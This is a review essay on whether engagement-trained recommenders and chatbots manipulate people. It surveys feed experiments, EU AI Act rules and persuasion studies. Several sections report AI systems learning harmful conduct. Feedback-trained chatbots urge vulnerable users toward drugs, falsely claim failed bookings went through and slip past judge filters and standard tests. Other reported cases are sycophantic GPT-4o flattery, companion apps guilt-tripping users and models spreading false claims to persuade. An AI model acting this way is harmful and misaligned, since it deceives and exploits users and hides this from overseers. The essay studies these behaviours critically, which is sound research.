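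A more basic problem is that the system may change the meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin admit this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But the restaurant is a much weaker influence than years of using such a system every day.

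Asking the viewer both before and after the change would help with some cases. If they said in January that they would like to enjoy lighter programmes, and are pleased in December that they do, there seems little to complain about. If they did not want the change in January and dislike it in December, the complaint is strong. The difficult cases are viewers who objected beforehand and are delighted afterwards, because successful manipulation and a good education can both produce that reaction.

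How to judge those viewers depends on what it means to run your own life. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe two main families of theory. In one, people are autonomous if they act on motives they recognise as their own. On this view the delighted viewer counts as autonomous however the service produced the delight, so these theories have trouble accounting for manipulation. In the other, people are autonomous if they respond to reasons that others can also recognise. An outsider can then ask, for example, whether the viewer can still switch off when there is an exam in the morning. Its supporters have to explain, without being arbitrary, why a recommender's influence undermines autonomy when growing up in a family that loved quiz shows doesn't.

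### Definitions for testing and for law

Philosophers have not agreed on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, but developers and regulators need a definition now. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives the working definition that Google DeepMind uses in its tests. Under this definition, rational persuasion appeals to facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

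The paper separates two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from the attempt to manipulate, even a failed one, because the attempt doesn't respect the person's reasoning. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and the change is against their interests. If a companion app flatters a user to keep them chatting, it causes process harm even if they dismiss the flattery and log off. If they stay up chatting until three and miss work, it also causes outcome harm.

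Not everyone accepts that manipulation is always harmful. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test whether it does.

In an experiment with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues used the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. These are sensible choices, but neither exactly matches the definition. A cue may be accidental, and a belief may change because of good arguments in the same conversation. The control group also read material that favoured one side, so a measured effect has to come from something beyond one-sidedness. The rent-control feed would be close to this control condition.

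The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, focuses on outcomes. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

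*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, criticised an earlier draft of the Act for concentrating on subliminal techniques, which have little proven effect. It also recommended that legislators count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The adopted text covers more techniques but still sets the threshold at significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold in their tests, partly because seriously harming volunteers would be unethical and partly because small harms can add up. If a system costs 20 million people £3 each, nobody loses much, but the total loss is £60 million.

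Most of the four invented systems would probably fall outside the ban. A new fondness for quiz shows is unlikely to count as a significant harm, and it would be difficult to prove that one reader's opinion of rent control had harmed anyone. If the companion app's flattery adds 20 minutes to every day's chat, however, each user spends about 120 more hours a year on it, and a court could reasonably rule either way on whether that harm is significant.

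Unintended manipulation is also a hard case under this wording. The company doesn't have to intend to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough, and the Act's preamble adds that it doesn't have to intend the harm. But the techniques must be deceptive, subliminal or "purposefully" manipulative. If software found a manipulative technique by trial and error, lawyers could argue about whether the manipulation was purposeful.

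## Whether training for engagement produces manipulation in practice

If training for engagement leaves people with more quarrels or more flattery, the system may be catering to reactions they already have, or it may be shaping people so that they react more. Russell's argument about incentives predicts that it shapes people.

Suppose a reader clicks on 10% of angry posts and 5% of calm ones. Out of every 100 posts, a feed with 20 angry ones gets 6 clicks, and a feed with 60 angry ones gets 8, even though the reader's click rates are the same in both cases. If months of angry posts then raised the reader's click rate on them to 15%, the second feed would get 11 clicks, and the extra three would come from shaping the reader.

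A system that only appeals to reactions people already have can still be manipulative. On Klenk's account, a company manipulates people if it provokes them only because provocation gets replies, even if their opinions don't change. But such a system is limited by those existing reactions, whereas one that shapes people could keep creating new ones.

Good evidence of shaping would show that people changed, that the change made them engage more, and that training favoured the system's behaviour because of that increase in engagement. A change in attitudes isn't enough, because attitudes can also change in ways that don't increase engagement.

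### Turning the algorithm off

The best-known early tests took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the normal ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes up to three months later. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), related trials that cut reshared posts, or showed people less from like-minded sources, also had no effect on attitudes.

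The normal feed may have looked better in this comparison than it usually is. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made emergency changes after the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues didn't account for them. The trial also took the algorithm away from people who were already used to it. If it had changed them years earlier, a few months without it might not have reversed the effect.

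### What the ranking selects

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user's set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in their set in random order.

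The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 SD. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the date-ordered feed (−0.18 SD). In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had kept people on the site longer. So people apparently spent time on political posts they would rather not have seen.

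Asking people what they want only partly solved the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

People rated each tweet just after reading it, so the study doesn't show whether any of these feelings lasted. It may also understate the algorithm's influence. People choose whom to follow partly from what the algorithm has shown them, so the date-ordered feed would also reflect the algorithm's past recommendations.

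A newer study suggests how a feed can end up showing people what they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm was more likely to promote the ones that didn't match (a correlation of −0.15).

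People generally liked and reposted posts that fit their values. This was much less true of replies, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with a post, the ranker counts the reply as a strong sign of interest, and the feed shows them more posts to argue with. X has since published a lower weight for replies, which would presumably weaken the loop.

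This loop can run without changing anyone, because the algorithm only has to learn that a person argues and then serve that habit, even though this is rather unhelpful to the person. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether the loop is causal, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

### Changing the posts

Two experiments changed people's feeds without help from the platforms. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. About one post in ten met this standard.

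After three days with the ordinary feed, the extension spent a week either pushing flagged posts far down or adding more of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. Both shifts are still small on the 100-point scale, and the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

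What people see can therefore change how they feel. But time on the site, reposts and likes didn't change significantly in either version, and flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts. A ranker trained on engagement would have had little reason to make people more hostile in this particular way. (It might still show them more hostile posts, because political posts in general got more engagement than other posts and about a third of them were flagged.)

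Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on a desktop computer with a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankings. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

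Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

If platforms profited from keeping people hostile, making people less hostile should have reduced engagement. Engagement may have fallen on two of the platforms, but only by a tiny amount, and it rose on X. The rankings also replaced some of the posts, so the change in use may have come from the different posts rather than from any change in the people. Both experiments probably understate what a platform could do, since the researchers couldn't alter feeds on phones or influence what other people wrote.

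### Turning the algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked feed and a date-ordered one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this to randomly assign 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the date-ordered feed, so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some of them, which Meta's trials had not done.

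People who were switched from a date-ordered feed to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the date-ordered feed. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the two parties didn't change. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no detectable effect on any of these views.

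The most likely explanation is that people started following accounts the algorithm had shown them, particularly those of conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people's feeds were now ordered by date, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be nine percentage points higher than in the comparison group. If the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, turning off the algorithm won't remove that influence, which could explain why the Meta trials found nothing.

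However, the people who had chosen the date-ordered feed had gone out of their way to avoid the default, so they might react differently from other users to being put back on it. It is also unclear how much of the slant came from training for engagement. X's ranker promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, perhaps because they drew more replies and likes, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that such effects also depend on what a platform's owner wants.

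An experiment on Bluesky avoids this last problem, because the researchers built the rankers themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a date-ordered feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% afterwards. People who used it came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share significantly differently from people using the other feeds.

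That last result, a null, is probably the most direct field evidence on shaping. Earlier work had given some reason to expect an effect. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies on a simulated platform, with 7,295 participants. Engagement-based feeds led participants to overestimate how normal it was to post moralising and emotional political content, which made them more inclined to post it themselves. If people acted on such intentions, an engagement feed would gradually produce users who supply more of what it promotes. On Bluesky, users apparently didn't act on them, at least within two months.

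### Simulated shoppers

Two months is a short time to study a feedback loop, and nobody outside a platform can easily run a real one for years. Yang and colleagues simulated one instead. They built 5,000 artificial shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. Each was a language model with a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picked one item from a recommended list, and the recommender was then retrained on all the choices.

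Generative recommenders narrowed the range of products each shopper saw, but less than two older designs did, and different shoppers' lists became similar more slowly. The feedback still reduced the range of item codes the models used. Larger models kept a broader range and were less likely to lose niche products. This is mild evidence that a more capable recommender does not necessarily narrow people's tastes, but it comes only from products such as toys and staplers.

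A simulation like this can show how repeated retraining changes a catalogue if shoppers behave as the programmers assume, but not how real people change. A language model periodically rewrote each simulated shopper's profile from the shopper's whole history of choices, always keeping the original profile as an anchor, so the model's instructions largely determined how far a shopper's tastes could move. The study also measured the products on offer, and a narrow list of toys is little evidence of anyone's beliefs.

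### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

A chatbot can write material that provokes or flatters users, whereas a feed has to find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot would learn to write if its developers trained it on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

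They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Apparent success | To claim that the booking went through, or to talk the user out of it |
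| Advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Later replies, if the user had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics: a user's question gives away their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model had almost never behaved badly in most of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The training method relied on the chatbot occasionally producing a slightly more harmful reply by chance and getting a better rating for it, and had no special way of searching for tricks.

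Not all real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of vulnerable users usually hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions were less direct.

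An invented example shows why training leads there. Suppose that sensible advice earns a thumbs-up from 60% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Out of 100 users, two of them vulnerable, the chatbot can expect these totals:

| Policy | Thumbs-up per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 59.2 |
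| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6 |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable two only | 60.6 |

Targeting earns the most but raises the total by only 1.4, so a developer looking at average ratings would see a small, welcome improvement.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their harmful chatbots through published tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all. This makes sense because a test that doesn't resemble a conversation with a vulnerable user contains nothing to trigger the harmful behavior.

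The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The chatbot's scores on the standard tests did improve, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy used a different language model as a judge, which removed conversations it considered harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge had much more difficulty identifying this as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot could still become harmful by learning only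 from borderline conversations that the judge had not removed.

Williams and colleagues also let some chatbots write out private reasoning before they replied. In that reasoning, the chatbots nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. This is not proof of good or bad intentions, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, since trying something harmful always led to a good experience. The experiments show that models will learn to exploit a weakness in people's ratings if there is one, but not how common such weaknesses are. The model was also small even by 2024 standards, although the same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers also cite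 a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince raters that wrong answers were right.

Finally, these chatbots planned only one or two replies ahead. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. They plausibly attribute both results to a weakness in their training method, but the experiment still provides no evidence of manipulation over weeks or months.

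### Competing for sales, votes and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a different reward, the preference of a simulated audience. Two small models, Llama and Qwen, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In some runs they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

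The trained models usually became more popular and less honest. Misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and misbehaviour type, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

The best-known figure is a 189% rise in Qwen's false claims on social media, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, which accompanied a 7.5-point gain in how often the audience preferred the trained model. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its false claims fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. A 14% rise in misleading sales pitches meant about 27 in 1,024 instead of 23. Competition for approval often made these models less honest, but not always, and most of their messages contained no detected problem.

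El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. That suggests the simulated customers weren't wildly unrealistic. They did no similar check for votes or likes.

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and unintentionally made it flatter users so heavily that the company began withdrawing the update within days. The new version praised poor ideas and, by OpenAI's own account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

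OpenAI said in a post the following week that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it.

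This is close to what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, including the reassuring test results. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The flattery quickly became a public joke because it was obvious and aimed at nearly everyone. A model that flattered only 2% of its users would have been far less likely to attract attention.

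### Companion apps

Companion apps have a motive to keep people talking. In 2025, researchers at Harvard Business School led by Julian De Freitas examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion chatbots. About 40% of the time, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, these tactics produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a neutral reply. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance more than enjoyment, and many said they were more likely to stop using the app.

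The tactics plainly work for a few minutes, though their origin is less clear. A chatbot might have learned clingy goodbyes from engagement data, but it could equally have learned them from fiction, or a designer could have asked for them.

The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

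At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to warm versions were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person followed this pattern.

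A myopic system could produce this effect by accident. People rate warmth highly in a first conversation, so training on single conversations would favour warmth, and users' wish to come back would develop later. If a company then kept whichever version retained the most users, it would be selecting for versions that create that wish, much as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Kirk and colleagues also found that newer models tend to be warmer. The typical model released in 2025 was approaching the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial.

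### Serving or shaping?

| Evidence | Which pattern it supports |
|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Neither, because removing a feed can't show what it did earlier |
| Milli and colleagues; Epstein and colleagues | Serving |
| Piccardi and colleagues; Stray and colleagues | Feeds can change people slightly, but with little sign that engagement benefits |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Partly shaping, since people changed whom they followed |
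| The Bluesky experiment | Serving, since perceptions changed but behaviour didn't |
| Yang and colleagues | Serving, among simulated shoppers |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | Serving |
| Williams and colleagues, booking and advice | Shaping, within one conversation |
| El and Zou | Mostly serving, with some short-lived shaping |
| The GPT-4o update | Serving |
| Farewells on companion apps | Serving, by exploiting guilt and curiosity |
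| Kirk and colleagues | Shaping is possible, but engagement training didn't cause it here |

The booking and advice settings are the clearest cases of shaping. In the booking setting, the chatbot gave users a false belief because users who held it gave better ratings. In the advice setting, it changed what users did because users who acted that way were happier later in the conversation. Some of the false claims in El and Zou's study presumably worked like the booking lie, by making a product sound worth buying. A false belief about a flight would last only until the user reached the airport, and all of these users were simulated.

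Two studies each provide part of the evidence on lasting changes in real people. Gauthier and colleagues studied the feed on X and found changes that persisted after people stopped seeing it, but didn't test whether people's new opinions made them use X more. The change that Kirk and colleagues found would bring people back to a chatbot, but the researchers produced it themselves by adjusting the chatbot.

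## Whether persuasive power grows with capability

A system trained for engagement may gain from changing its users, but how much it can change them depends on how persuasive it is. If persuasive power rises with general capability, each new generation of models could make the problem worse. If it depends more on how a company trains and instructs its model, a fairly ordinary model could already be very persuasive, and a much more capable one might not be much more so.

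### Size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments designed to separate these influences. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared their final ratings with those of people who hadn't had such a chat.

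Larger models were more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models the same chat training. Among these, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised its persuasive effect by 1.8 points. Among models that companies had tuned in their own ways, the increase was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the models, it was 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling an effect of 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power.

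Tuning could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outside estimates put the two at the same scale. The trend predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most, which is a crude version of testing arguments on a simulated person. With this method, a small Llama model shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. The method helped less with models that companies had already tuned, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice.

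Finally, the researchers compared eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
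|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power (all models) | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's retuning of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (company-tuned models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The gains in persuasion usually came with more errors. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors probably increase because a model that tries to produce more and more supporting facts runs out of good ones. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a large Llama model told to make things up made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would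 move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Instructions to use facts don't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instructions cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The paper measured the share of people who supported a policy, so its figures aren't comparable with those above. It also compared chatbots with a real campaign video about college fees for illegal immigrants, and found that the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

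An earlier study by some of the same researchers, with an older Claude model, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign ads. Chen and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI has made it more persuasive. They may be right, but their ranking of models doesn't follow general ability closely. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in their first experiment on most measures, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high on a hard academic exam as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier.

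### Knowing the listener

One way greater capability could increase influence is through better models of users. In the 2025 experiments, some chatbots were given the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and others were also trained on nine facts such as age and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the typical effect of about 9 points, and no version added more than one point.

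Matz and colleagues (2024) had reached the more worrying conclusion that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' personalities or values were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Part of the conflict may come from the teams' different comparisons. An unmatched message is the same for everyone, but even a chatbot with no personal data can respond to what the person types. The conversation may therefore already provide most of the benefit of personalisation.

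Neither result is strong evidence about an assistant with access to years of someone's chats. Those chats could show which arguments had worked on that person before, which nine demographic facts can't reveal. The 2025 finding is good evidence that a short profile doesn't make a chatbot irresistible, but weaker evidence about the detailed user models that a platform could build.

### Competing with experts

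*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who had strong reasons to do well. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy positions. The AI had instructions to use facts, and the best human persuaders could win £1,000.

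| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
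| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament started with 1,154 people, so its top performers were not average crowd workers. The debaters chose the issues themselves. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI.

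The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They came back with longer messages and 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. (The coached debaters' gap of 4.1 points comes from a comparison within the second experiment. The equivalent gap before coaching was 6.0 points, not the 4.6 in the table, which pools several experiments.)

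The last experiment tested whether people would donate money. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the chat, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The average donation was 6.6p higher after a chat with a canvasser, and 21.3p higher after a chat with the AI, than after a chat about an unrelated topic.

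AI chats also seem to influence political action. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of 14,779 British adults in which a ten-minute chat raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. But the methods that change opinions may differ from those that change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which chats full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

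### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To see how much speed and length mattered, the researchers made one group of AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a debater.

Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

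Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of its planned conversations that the model has finished. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

When the AI wrote at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had about as many turns as before but roughly 12 checkable claims instead of 37. People said they had learned less and found the arguments weaker. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood also fell, but only about half as much.

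The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. The researchers point out several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that convinces a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which brought the debaters to only about 4.6, yet they tied with a slowed-down AI that made 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or done something else that the AI didn't.

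### Would more intelligence add much?

Persuasive power might not grow with capability if AI's advantage is mainly volume. Current models already write faster than anyone can read. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If tripling the number of claims again had the same effect, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the same number of words per claim, those would take nearly 25 minutes to read, and the typical conversation lasted 14. In that case, people's time and patience set the limit, and a more intelligent model would soon reach it. The AI's human-length replies were also no better than a good debater's, which suggests that the models weren't superhuman per word.

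The opposite reading is that more intelligent persuaders choose better claims. A weak persuader might need 30 facts to include the one that matters to a particular listener, while a stronger one could identify that fact and lead with it. Influence could then keep growing without longer messages. The debaters' success with few claims suggests there is room for such improvement.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives some evidence on how chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories. The researchers started with a chatbot that answers a believer's reasons with evidence, then changed one feature at a time and measured the average fall in belief on a 100-point scale.

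| Version of the chatbot | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The chatbot told only to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as the one told to persuade them. A developer therefore can't assume that a system won't change people's beliefs just because nobody told it to persuade.

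The result for shorter replies is compatible with volume being important. Halving the length cut the number of claims only from about 26 to 18. If claims worked as they did in the 2026 experiments, that would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, and this study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount, but they haven't tested this directly.

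A better test would give weaker and stronger models the same limits on length and speed. If the stronger models were still more persuasive, the difference would have to come from the content of their messages. For now, the modest gains from size suggest that more intelligence would help somewhat in a single short chat. The experiments, and the ceiling that other researchers found for single messages, provide little evidence about whether it would help more over a long relationship, where a system has time to learn what works.

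### Does the truth have an advantage?

If facts are what persuade people, honest systems might have an advantage, because true claims have more evidence behind them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The model was free to lie unless the researchers told it to be accurate.

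| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

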